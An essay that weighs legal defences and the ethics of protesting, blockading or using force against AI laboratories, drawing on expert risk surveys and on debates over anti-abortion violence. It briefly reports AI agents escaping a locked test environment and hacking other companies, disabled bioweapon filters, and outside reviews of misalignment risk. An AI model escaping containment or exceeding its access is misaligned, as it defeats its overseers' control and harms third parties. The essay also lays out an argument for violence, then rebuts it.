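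The Attorney General has a point, because for these offences the ruling brings the law close to judging people by their own beliefs, however weak their evidence. But the ruling covers only some charges, and a judge can still reject a belief so unreasonable that the defendant can't have held it in good faith. It may also help fewer people over time, because an activist who has read the ruling will find it hard to claim she thought necessity covered a trespass she had planned for weeks.

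Kaufmyn's jury convicted her under the same trespass provision as Hsiung's. Her belief in necessity could therefore have mattered to that charge even if Begert had ruled out necessity as a defence. That is another possible reason for Russell's testimony, so the testimony doesn't prove that the jury considered whether the blockade was justified.

### Climate protesters in Washington State

Courts outside California have been more generous to defendants. The Washington State Supreme Court Committee on Jury Instructions' *WPIC 18.02 Necessity—Defense* (2021) doesn't require an emergency. The defendant must prove that she reasonably believed her crime was necessary to "avoid or minimize" a harm, that this harm was greater than the harm she caused, that she hadn't brought about the threatened harm, and that she had no reasonable legal alternative. A defendant who could only hope to reduce a disaster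 slightly has a much better chance under this test than under California's.

The state's Supreme Court applied it to climate protest in 2021, in a case usually named after the prosecutor, Lawrence Haskell. George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to stop trains carrying coal and oil. Haskell argued that Taylor had legal alternatives, as people in a democracy nearly always do. The court held that an alternative may not be reasonable if people have tried it repeatedly without success, and that Taylor had offered enough evidence for a jury to decide. The judges in Hsiung's case said they disagreed with this ruling so far as it conflicted with California's decisions.

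An earlier case in the same state involved Ken Ward. In October 2016 he and four other activists closed valves on pipelines carrying oil from Canada's tar sands, then waited for the police. In 2019 the Washington Court of Appeals held that the trial judge should have let him argue necessity, though, as Brownlee notes, it didn't find that he met the conditions for that defense. Other members of the group were preparing to argue necessity in Minnesota when Stephenson (2018) wrote *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists*. They never got to, because the judge acquitted them for lack of evidence that they had damaged the pipeline.

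According to Brownlee, juries are often sympathetic to climate activists who plead necessity, while judges have tended to dismiss the plea. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had done £30,000 of damage to a power station. Jurors may simply be less cautious than judges, but jurors in a climate case also have a simpler question to decide, since scientists broadly agree that burning coal and oil does serious harm. They can concentrate on whether the protest was useful and whether anything else would have worked. If a blockade of an AI laboratory came before a court in Washington State, the jurors would also have to judge the threat itself.

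Judges have good reason to be careful with disputed threats. If jurors could acquit anyone who seemed sincere about preventing deaths, they could also acquit people who commit crimes while demonstrating at clinics that provide abortions, many of whom sincerely believe they are saving lives. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal refused the defence to demonstrators who had committed crimes at such a clinic, because they were interfering with other people's constitutional rights. That reason doesn't transfer directly to AI companies.

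### Brownlee's excuse from conviction

Brownlee proposes a defence that would avoid the argument about the threat. She argues that Horder's excuse for private conscientious refusal applies more readily to nonviolent civil disobedients, because they act openly and bear the risks of acting on their convictions.

Under such a defence, Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail would be directly relevant, because the jurors would have to decide whether she held a deep conviction. They could do that without deciding whether AI will kill everyone. They are probably much better at judging a person's sincerity than at settling an argument between computer scientists.

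If courts regularly accepted deep conviction as an excuse, protesters would no longer risk much, and jurors would lose one of the best signs of how strongly protesters believe in their cause. This is a version of Lai's puzzle. The excuse also needs a limit, because an attacker may be as deeply convinced as someone at a sit-in. Brownlee confines it to nonviolent acts, which seems right, but the limit then depends on how much harm the act does, not on how deeply anyone is convinced.

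Judges can already give some credit for sincerity when sentencing. Brownlee describes a case from 2011 in which a jury had convicted 20 environmentalists of planning to occupy an English power station. The judge spared 18 of them jail and called them "decent men and women with a genuine concern for others". Leniency of this kind lets a court recognise that protesters meant well without telling the next group it may do the same. Kaufmyn could have received a year and got two weeks, though nobody has reported whether her sincerity was the reason.

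### Are courts harder on protesters than on defenders?

Someone who pleads self-defence in California must prove much less than someone who pleads necessity. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3470. Right to Self-Defense or Defense of Another (Non-Homicide)* (2025), the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did not act in lawful defence. The Council's *CALCRIM No. 505. Justifiable Homicide* puts the same burden on the prosecution when the defendant has killed someone.

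Suppose the jurors think there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant meets the legal test. They must acquit her if she pleads self-defence, because a 30 per cent chance of innocence is surely a reasonable doubt, but they must convict her if she pleads necessity.

A defender doesn't have to retreat, even if retreating would have kept her safe, while a protester has to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. If the defender reasonably believed she was in danger, it doesn't matter whether she was. A protester's reasonable belief counts too, but under the necessity instruction, some matters, such as whether she had an alternative, are also questions of fact.

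So a woman who sat quietly in a doorway and pleads necessity may have to prove more than a man who broke someone's jaw and pleads self-defence. The usual legal explanation is that necessity doesn't cancel any part of the offence, so the court is only deciding whether to forgo punishment for reasons of public policy. A better explanation is that a defender typically harms the person who seems to be attacking her, while someone who acts from necessity often burdens people who have threatened nobody, as in a lesser-evil justification. The protester also chose when to act and had time to collect evidence, so it seems fair to expect her to produce it.

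But this compares a protester who fears a distant disaster with a defender who is about to be punched. The attacker at the plant couldn't use the defender's easier rules, because self-defence covers only imminent danger. The jury instruction on self-defence excludes future harm "no matter how great or how likely the harm is believed to be", so his defence would fail whether the chance of disaster within a few years was one in ten or 99 in 100. A court would probably convict the sitter of trespass and the attacker of a serious assault. His sentence would be much longer because he broke a man's arm, even if his evidence about the plant was as good as hers.

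## How strong is the evidence that protesters against AI laboratories can offer?

A juror who believed everything Stuart Russell said at Wynd Kaufmyn's trial could still have doubted that blocking OpenAI's doors would do any good. Someone who tries to stop a laboratory's work has to accept at least five claims, not just that AI is dangerous. Informed people dispute some of these claims much more than others.

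| What the protester has to believe | How disputed it is |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause mass death | Fairly little, though some critics call it science fiction |
| The chance is substantial | Very, with estimates from under 1% to 25% |
| The danger is near | Very, with dates from 2027 to late this century |
| This company's work contributes to it | Less, at least for the leading companies |
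| Stopping this company would reduce it | Very, because its rivals would carry on |

To say that AI is dangerous, a protester needs to believe only that it could cause mass death and that the chance is substantial. If she sits in a doorway to ask for regulation, she needs to believe little more about the threat. But a blockade meant to prevent the disaster depends on all five claims. If the danger is decades away, there is time for lawful methods. If the company doesn't contribute to it, the blockaders have picked the wrong target, and if stopping the company wouldn't help, they have burdened its staff for nothing.

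Suppose a protester is 95 per cent sure that AI could cause mass death. If it could, she is 70 per cent sure that the chance is substantial, and if it is, 60 per cent sure that the danger is near. Granting all that, she is 80 per cent sure that OpenAI's work contributes to it, and if so, 30 per cent sure that stopping OpenAI would reduce it. Her confidence that AI is dangerous is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67 per cent. Her confidence in everything the blockade depends on is

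0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10.

A protester can sincerely say that AI is dangerous while thinking it 90 per cent likely that some step in the case for blockading OpenAI is wrong. The remaining 10 per cent is her confidence that ending OpenAI's work would help. Her confidence that a blockade would help should be lower still, because a blockade might not end that work.

Each figure after the first is conditional on the earlier claims being true, because the claims aren't independent. For example, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research makes a disaster seem both more likely and closer. Someone who estimated those two probabilities separately and multiplied them as if unrelated would get too low a figure. But the disaster being close can also weaken the case for a blockade, because if several companies are within months of building dangerous AI, closing one of them gains very little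 time.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists and people from industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The overall figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

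| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

Even a 2 per cent chance of losing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, amounts to 16 million expected deaths. Few governments would knowingly license a factory that carried such a risk. So a protester can probably defend the claim that the chance is substantial by citing experts who aren't especially alarmed.

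A protester can't use the same experts to defend Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL" (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). The median expert puts the chance that AI will kill even a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2%.

Other experts give much higher figures. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it at more than 10 per cent within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated 25 per cent within a few decades.

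AI researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2023, the organisers of a survey asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question set no deadline. It also covered outcomes in which people lose control of their future but survive, so 5 per cent isn't an estimate of the probability of mass death.

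Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that too much focus on speculative scenarios draws attention away from harms AI already does. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median estimate was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This answers the worry that one odd wording produced the result, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at forecasting catastrophes, since there is no record of past catastrophes of this kind to test their forecasts against.

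Asking researchers what worries them most is also different from asking how likely they think extinction is. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers and reports that researchers' concerns were "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. But a researcher who worries most about surveillance might still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent.

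*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried choose to study them. Protesters should take the second possibility seriously. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk was around 50 per cent before anyone had spoken, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. A protester who often attends such events could easily overestimate how many experts agree with her.

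### Is it near?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the same panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying that one in four chance by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039.

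The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an AI to match a laboratory's own researchers sometime in 2027. It fears that such a system could improve itself until nobody could control it. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) also reports that some experts think superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, could arrive in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

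There is good reason to suspect the panel's dates are too late. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

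A protester who thinks AI is following the panel's rapid scenario can fairly use its estimate for that scenario, 5 per cent by 2050 instead of 2 per cent. But faster progress doesn't by itself show that a catastrophe is near. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and that AI may automate AI research, but deny that this must end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect slow change in people and organisations to limit how quickly AI has effects.

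Their argument is a serious obstacle for a blockader because it allows for impressive AI progress. A series of astonishing mathematical proofs by AI would fit their view as well as hers, since computers can check proofs. She would need evidence that AI is also getting better at the messier work that taking control of a society would involve. The three authors also want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which would help with many dangers whether or not anyone stops a particular company.

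### One company among several

Evidence about particular companies is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Both episodes show that these companies can lose track of their own safeguards, though nobody has linked either to a death.

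In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers at METR, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended them to have. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

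In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. It also found that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These reviews make it hard for a blockader to claim that the models then in use were about to kill anyone. She has a better case for saying that the companies are building towards models that might, because limited capability becomes less reassuring with each new model.

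It is much harder to show that stopping one company would help. Axios describes the laboratories as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but would fall behind if it slowed alone. If blockaders closed Anthropic, its researchers could take jobs elsewhere and its customers could switch to a rival, which might be less careful. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company at length in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but thinks its safety culture is relatively strong, though still inadequate.

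The protester could answer that if a leading AI company closed, its rivals would feel less pressure to hurry and would have fewer discoveries to copy. That may be true, but nobody has tested it by closing such a company, and she couldn't predict the rivals' reaction just by learning more about how dangerous AI is.

### Wanting a slowdown without expecting extinction

Protesters can point to much broader support for slowing AI down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the one-sentence letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington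 to slow AI down*.

Someone could sign that sentence while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as a shipowner can fit lifeboats without expecting the ship to sink. In its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI refers only to a need for pacing "at some point in the future".

More than half the AI researchers in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. People may want a slower pace because they fear for their jobs or worry about cyberattacks. Protesters can therefore cite these results in support of regulation, but not as proof that most people expect AI to kill everyone.

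Supporting a slowdown in AI development can be very different from supporting a halt, as Amodei's proposals show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But he opposes a general pause, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban. He may think the danger is real and still disagree with Stop AI about what would reduce it.

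### Warnings from people who sell the product

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx, by contrast, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look more powerful and their ordinary harms look smaller.

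A company may exaggerate what its products could do to attract investors. It may also want rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Mowshowitz wrote that a bill Anthropic had drafted would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. The warnings in Anthropic's share offering documents are weaker evidence than they look, because companies list remote dangers there partly to protect themselves if investors later sue.

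Yet companies also have strong reasons to play the danger down, because customers don't want a product that might kill them and frightened legislators might ban it. Coxon said that executives speak more mildly about the danger in public than in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe, but outsiders can't check those private conversations.

Coxon is more like the engineer who has seen the plant's unpublished tests than the protester who has read only the published studies. Insiders know what unreleased models can do and how carefully their colleagues work, so their warnings should count most on how near powerful AI is and what their own company contributes. Todd's comparison supports this, since company leaders forecast progress better than most outsiders did. But insiders have no comparable experience of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, or of what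 rivals would do if their company closed.

### What can a lay protester check?

A protester with no technical training can take most of the steps Bryan expects of those who want to check their claims. She can read the expert surveys and METR's reviews in a weekend. She can also read Kapoor and his colleagues, and ask someone at a laboratory, or a critic like Marx, what she has got wrong. From these steps alone, she would learn that "AI will kill us all" goes well beyond what most experts believe.

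Company secrecy keeps some of the other evidence from protesters. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. This may well be a good reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race, but the removal means that a protester has to trust METR's judgement where she might have formed her own.

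Secrecy can also mislead people who do check. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have been too reassured.

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues that outside scientists also face a "massive information asymmetry". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Federal agencies also keep information secret. The group Protect Democracy has sued to make them disclose how they test advanced models, according to TechRadar, while the White House argues that parts of this work must stay secret.

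Bryan holds that the duty to check is stronger where people have roughly equal political influence and reasonably good sources of information. American protesters have a free press and much published research, so secrecy excuses them only for not knowing particular facts. They aren't entitled to assume that the hidden evidence is alarming. METR's staff saw much of that evidence and still found several plausible interpretations.

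Secrecy also doesn't excuse the protester from considering whether a blockade would help. The evidence about that concerns competitors, legislators and public opinion, and most of it isn't secret. Secrecy does give her an excellent reason to demand disclosure, and she can defend that demand without knowing what the companies would disclose.

### Have protesters run out of lawful options?

Four nonprofits sued leading AI companies on 12 November 2026, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and quote warnings from the companies' own executives. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

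The suit may fail, but it has two advantages over a blockade. It targets five leading developers at once, so a victory would leave fewer rivals to continue the work. And the nonprofits don't have to prove that extinction is coming because, as Nagle notes, they also complain about cyberattacks.

Legislators have started to listen too. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September at a Senate hearing about attacks by rogue AI (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Protesters may have had a fair complaint in 2024 that powerful people had shut their argument out, but these events make that complaint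 harder to sustain.

Whether these routes are fast enough depends on how near the danger is. The expert panel gave a one in four chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and an even chance by 2030. If AGI arrives around 2050, governments have plenty of time to impose legal restrictions. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, those restrictions may well come too late. So a protester who says she has no lawful option left is relying on the claim that the danger is near, which is one of the most disputed in her case.

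Expecting the danger soon doesn't justify the blockade either. A last resort has to offer some hope where courts and Congress offer none, and a few people blocking one company's door are even less likely than Congress to stop all its competitors in time. A short sit-in to urge Congress to act is easier to defend, because it can speed up a lawful process instead of replacing it. But now that legislators are paying attention, it is less clear what a sit-in would achieve that a lawful march wouldn't.

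## Does believing in the threat commit a protester to force?

Before her trial, Wynd Kaufmyn told KQED that she and her co-defendants believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". To explain why she had sat down in front of OpenAI's doors, she asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. A critic could ask her the same question, because sitting outside a closed office seems a strangely mild response to a risk of human extinction.

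We can call the critic's argument the consistency challenge:

1. If an activity is about to kill people, and force would save them, then force is permissible.
2. The blockader says that an activity is about to kill people.
3. So she must accept force, or admit that she believes less than she says.

Someone tempted by violence can use this argument to talk himself into an attack, and an opponent of the protesters can use it to show that they must be either dangerous or insincere.

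The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because the blockader hasn't said that force would save anyone. The first premise also leaves out whether the person harmed is liable and whether gentler means would work. Most replies to the challenge start from one of these gaps.

### Clinic blockades and killings

Opponents of abortion in the United States have argued for more than thirty years about whether their beliefs commit them to force. Many believe that abortion is the unjust killing of a child. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, groups such as Operation Rescue acted on that belief by sitting in front of clinic doors, and police made thousands of arrests. A few opponents of abortion killed people. A gunman shot Dr David Gunn dead in Pensacola, Florida, in 1993, and Paul Hill killed another doctor and the doctor's security guard there the next year.

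Hill argued that people may defend an unborn child with whatever force they may use to defend a born one. Christianity Today's editorial *Unjustifiable Homicide* (1993) had already set out this reasoning in order to reject it. Supporters of the killings reasoned that if you may shoot a killer who breaks into your home and threatens your children, you may also shoot an abortion doctor. Most anti-abortion organisations disagreed. First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) reports that the National Right to Life Committee said it "unequivocally" opposed what Hill had done. In line with the second option in the challenge's conclusion, the article suggests that people in the movement "often say things they do not and should not mean" when they call abortion the killing of children.

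First Things also asked prominent opponents of abortion to answer Hill, and their replies appeared in the symposium *Killing Abortionists*, by Alvare, Arkes and colleagues. Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, came closest to granting Hill's argument. He thought the answer "should be jarringly plain" to anyone who took the movement's beliefs seriously, and asked whether newspapers would have called Jews who killed guards at Auschwitz religious zealots. He still advised restraint, because the public would take any endorsement of Hill as permission for lawless killing.

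In *On anti-abortion violence*, Williams (2022) develops the comparison with the camps by imagining a country that kills thousands of unwanted young children every year in lightly guarded camps, where peaceful efforts to stop the killing have failed. The children are sedated and never know what is happening. Hardly anyone would deny that a resistance group could use violence to close the camps, within the usual moral limits. Williams argues that if a fetus has the same moral status as those children, it is very hard to explain why violence against clinics would always be wrong.

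He thinks such violence is so clearly wrong that any view of abortion that would justify it must be mistaken. In a 2015 poll of Americans he cites, 89 per cent said violence to prevent abortions was never justifiable and 3 per cent said it could be. He also uses the argument against defenders of abortion rights who believe that a fetus becomes a person at some point before birth and that some later abortions are unjustified.

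This way of avoiding the challenge won't work for AI. Whether a fetus has the moral status of a child is a moral question, so if an answer would justify something terrible, that can be a reason to reject it. But whether AI will kill people is a factual question, and the wrongness of attacking an engineer is not evidence that the system she is building is safe.

One reply to Williams doesn't carry over to AI either. *Against Anti-Abortion Violence* objects that his camps leave out the risks and burdens of pregnancy, and the rights that a woman and a fetus have in relation to each other. That may be a good answer about abortion, but AI developers have no comparable bodily connection to the people at risk.

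### Can she reject force on principle?

A pacifist denies the first premise, so the challenge doesn't apply to her. She can believe that extinction is certain and still refuse to hurt anyone. But she would also have to condemn the resistance in Williams's example, and he thinks hardly anyone can accept that conclusion. Pacifism is also difficult to maintain. Nat Hentoff, a newspaper columnist who contributed to the symposium, wrote that a consistent respect for life rules out all violence, but then admitted that he would use force to protect his own children.

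Helen Alvare, who worked for the American Catholic bishops, proposed a narrower principle that one may defend another person's life but may not intend to kill. Williams answers that this wouldn't rule out destroying a clinic when the attacker foresees but doesn't intend a night guard's death. An attacker could satisfy the rule by describing his aim carefully.

Hershenov and Reed (2021) take a more moderate line in *How Not to Defend the Unborn*, defending the mainstream anti-abortion position by rejecting the assumption that violence to save innocent people is always permissible. That assumption is surely false, since defensive force is permissible only under certain conditions. But the blockader still has to say which of those conditions an attack on an AI company would fail to meet.

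### Force that wouldn't work

Even if a protester is certain that AI will kill everyone, it doesn't follow that force would help. Her certainty makes *p* equal to 1 in the threshold formula, but *B*, the harm that force can be expected to avert, still has to be positive and large enough to outweigh any harm to people who aren't liable.

Most of Hill's critics in the symposium argued that killing abortion doctors wouldn't work. Frederica Mathewes-Green, of the National Women's Coalition for Life, wrote that as long as abortion was legal and women wanted it, someone would replace any doctor who was killed. Francis Canavan, a Jesuit political scientist, thought the killings saved very few lives and had set back the work of persuading the public "immeasurably". The Gospel Coalition's *You Asked* makes the same point using just war theory, which requires a reasonable hope of success.

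The killings also led the federal government to protect the clinics. Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994) reports that the government sent marshals, which an activist named Benham considered "a sad commentary". In 1994, after Gunn's death, Congress passed a law against using force or threats to interfere with people at clinics. The law also covers physical obstruction, so it applied to peaceful blockaders.

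Williams mentions research that found isolated attacks had a negligible long-term effect on the number of abortions in the United States. But he thinks futility is too weak an objection to violence. In a strongly religious society, attacks might win support instead of losing it, and the failure of isolated attacks may suggest only that attackers need a larger campaign. He quotes the legal philosopher John Finnis, who wrote that the "only good reason" he could see against violence was that, "under present circumstances", it would start a war without enough prospect of winning. To Williams this reads "like a warning from the future". He adds that people who recoil from the bombing of a clinic aren't thinking that it might not work.

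The reply is much stronger for AI than for abortion. On Hill's view of abortion, closing one clinic for a day could save particular lives. If extinction is coming, hurting one person at an AI company would save nobody, because the company would replace him while its rivals carried on. A larger campaign would injure more people and still leave competitors in other countries untouched. It would also give governments a reason to treat everyone who worries about AI as a security problem. So even someone certain of the threat has no good reason to think that *B* is positive, and has fairly good reason to think that it is negative.

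Williams is right that the belief that an attack would fail shouldn't be anyone's only reason for holding back. Someone with no other reason is no longer safe to be around once he stops believing that.

### Lawful means and private judgement

Bernard Nathanson, another contributor to the symposium, thought Hill would have been right to use lethal force, if necessary, had he caught the doctor beginning an abortion. But he objected to Hill setting himself up as "a dispenser of justice" while the courts, the legislatures and the streets were still open to him. Richard Land, of the Southern Baptist Convention, approved of people who illegally helped slaves escape through the Underground Railroad, and contrasted them with John Brown, who tried to start an armed slave revolt.

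Williams replies that defenders don't have to keep trying peaceful methods that are hopeless. If the people in the camps were adults who could vote but were always outvoted, they could still defend themselves. That is convincing, but it matters that people in the camps are dying now. Opponents of abortion also believe that the killing continues while they campaign, and that a law passed in ten years would come too late for millions. Protesters against AI fear a disaster that hasn't happened. A ban or treaty that arrives in time would save everyone, so they lose much less by being patient.

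How much this helps depends on how soon she expects the disaster. Someone who is certain it will happen next year can say that courts and legislatures are too slow. She is probably right, but their slowness doesn't make force any more likely to work.

Another reply is that private people have no authority to settle a public dispute by force. Canavan wrote that no legal system could let individuals decide whom to kill for their crimes, even if the crimes were real. If the law tolerated Hill, it would also let loose animal rights activists, environmentalists "and those who are fed up with environmentalists".

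This argument can persuade someone who is certain, because she can accept it without doubting herself. She only has to consider what would happen if everyone equally certain of something acted the same way. She thinks many of those people are wrong and wouldn't want them to act on their certainty, so she needs some reason why her own should count for more, and each of them would also say that they are right.

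Williams objects that a strict ban on private force would condemn the resistance in the camps, and that a ban covering only private people would allow violence against clinics if an anti-abortion government authorised it. Brennan's thesis of moral parity, that people may resist officials as they may resist anyone else, also counts against deferring to the state merely because it is the state. These are good reasons not to make the ban absolute. But in Williams's example nobody doubts that the children are dying, and the state is either killing them or letting it happen. When informed people disagree about whether there is a threat, they need a way to decide that doesn't depend on who strikes first. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* makes the related point that someone who thinks abortion is murder might still reject killing "because America is not Nazi Germany".

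The argument from authority also counts against a blockade meant to last until a company gives up, but it hardly counts against Kaufmyn's Saturday sit-in, which left everyone as free as before to reject her view.

### When the blockader has doubts

The people a protester might harm may not be liable to defensive force. A doctor who performs abortions knows what the procedure does and disagrees with Hill about its morality, whereas an AI researcher disagrees with the protesters about what will happen. Williams notes that philosophers dispute whether an honest moral mistake excuses someone as an honest factual mistake does. If both are mistaken, the researcher therefore has a better excuse than the doctor. Some researchers also took their jobs to make AI safer, and a guard or cleaner contributes almost nothing to any danger.

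If a protester is certain of the threat, this reply limits whom she could harm but doesn't rule out force altogether. As Williams points out, people sometimes justify harming those who aren't liable as the lesser evil. The reply is far stronger for a protester who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten. By her own estimate, the researcher she would be hurting most likely threatens nobody.

Her doubts also give her an answer to the second premise, which misdescribes her belief. Kaufmyn spoke of "a credible risk", and a person can sincerely believe in a risk without believing that an activity is about to kill people. Evidence she has checked with some care can be enough to justify delaying people at a door but well short of enough to justify injuring one of them. Only this reply explains how the same belief can justify a sit-in but not an attack. It also avoids Williams's complaint about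 reasons of the wrong kind, because it rests on the researcher's right not to be hurt on an unproven suspicion.

Most of Hill's critics couldn't argue from doubt about the threat. Canavan, Land and Mathewes-Green expressed no doubt that abortion kills children, so they had to argue from futility, lawful alternatives and authority. A protester whose sign reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL" is in the same position, because her sign expresses no doubt either. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, she should choose the second option in the challenge's conclusion and admit that she believes less than her sign claims. She probably has no reason to be embarrassed by that, since a one-in-ten chance is alarming enough.

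Someone who is certain on poor evidence is a harder case. His certainty doesn't improve his evidence, so the evidence still doesn't permit him to use force. But telling him so would do little good, because he doesn't think his evidence is poor. He is more likely to listen to the argument that violence would make the disaster harder to prevent, or to be struck by how many other people are just as certain of something else.

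### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. According to WIRED, an internal Slack message warned that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". KQED reports that the authorities believed the threats came from Sam Kirchner, the co-founder who had spoken at the February blockade. He missed a court hearing the same day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

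According to Stop AI, earlier that week Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety, and alerted security staff at the major companies. It also said it knew of no specific threat, but Goldman reports that callers had told the police he was threatening to "murder people". He was still missing in April 2026. Nobody has reported that he harmed anyone at an AI company.

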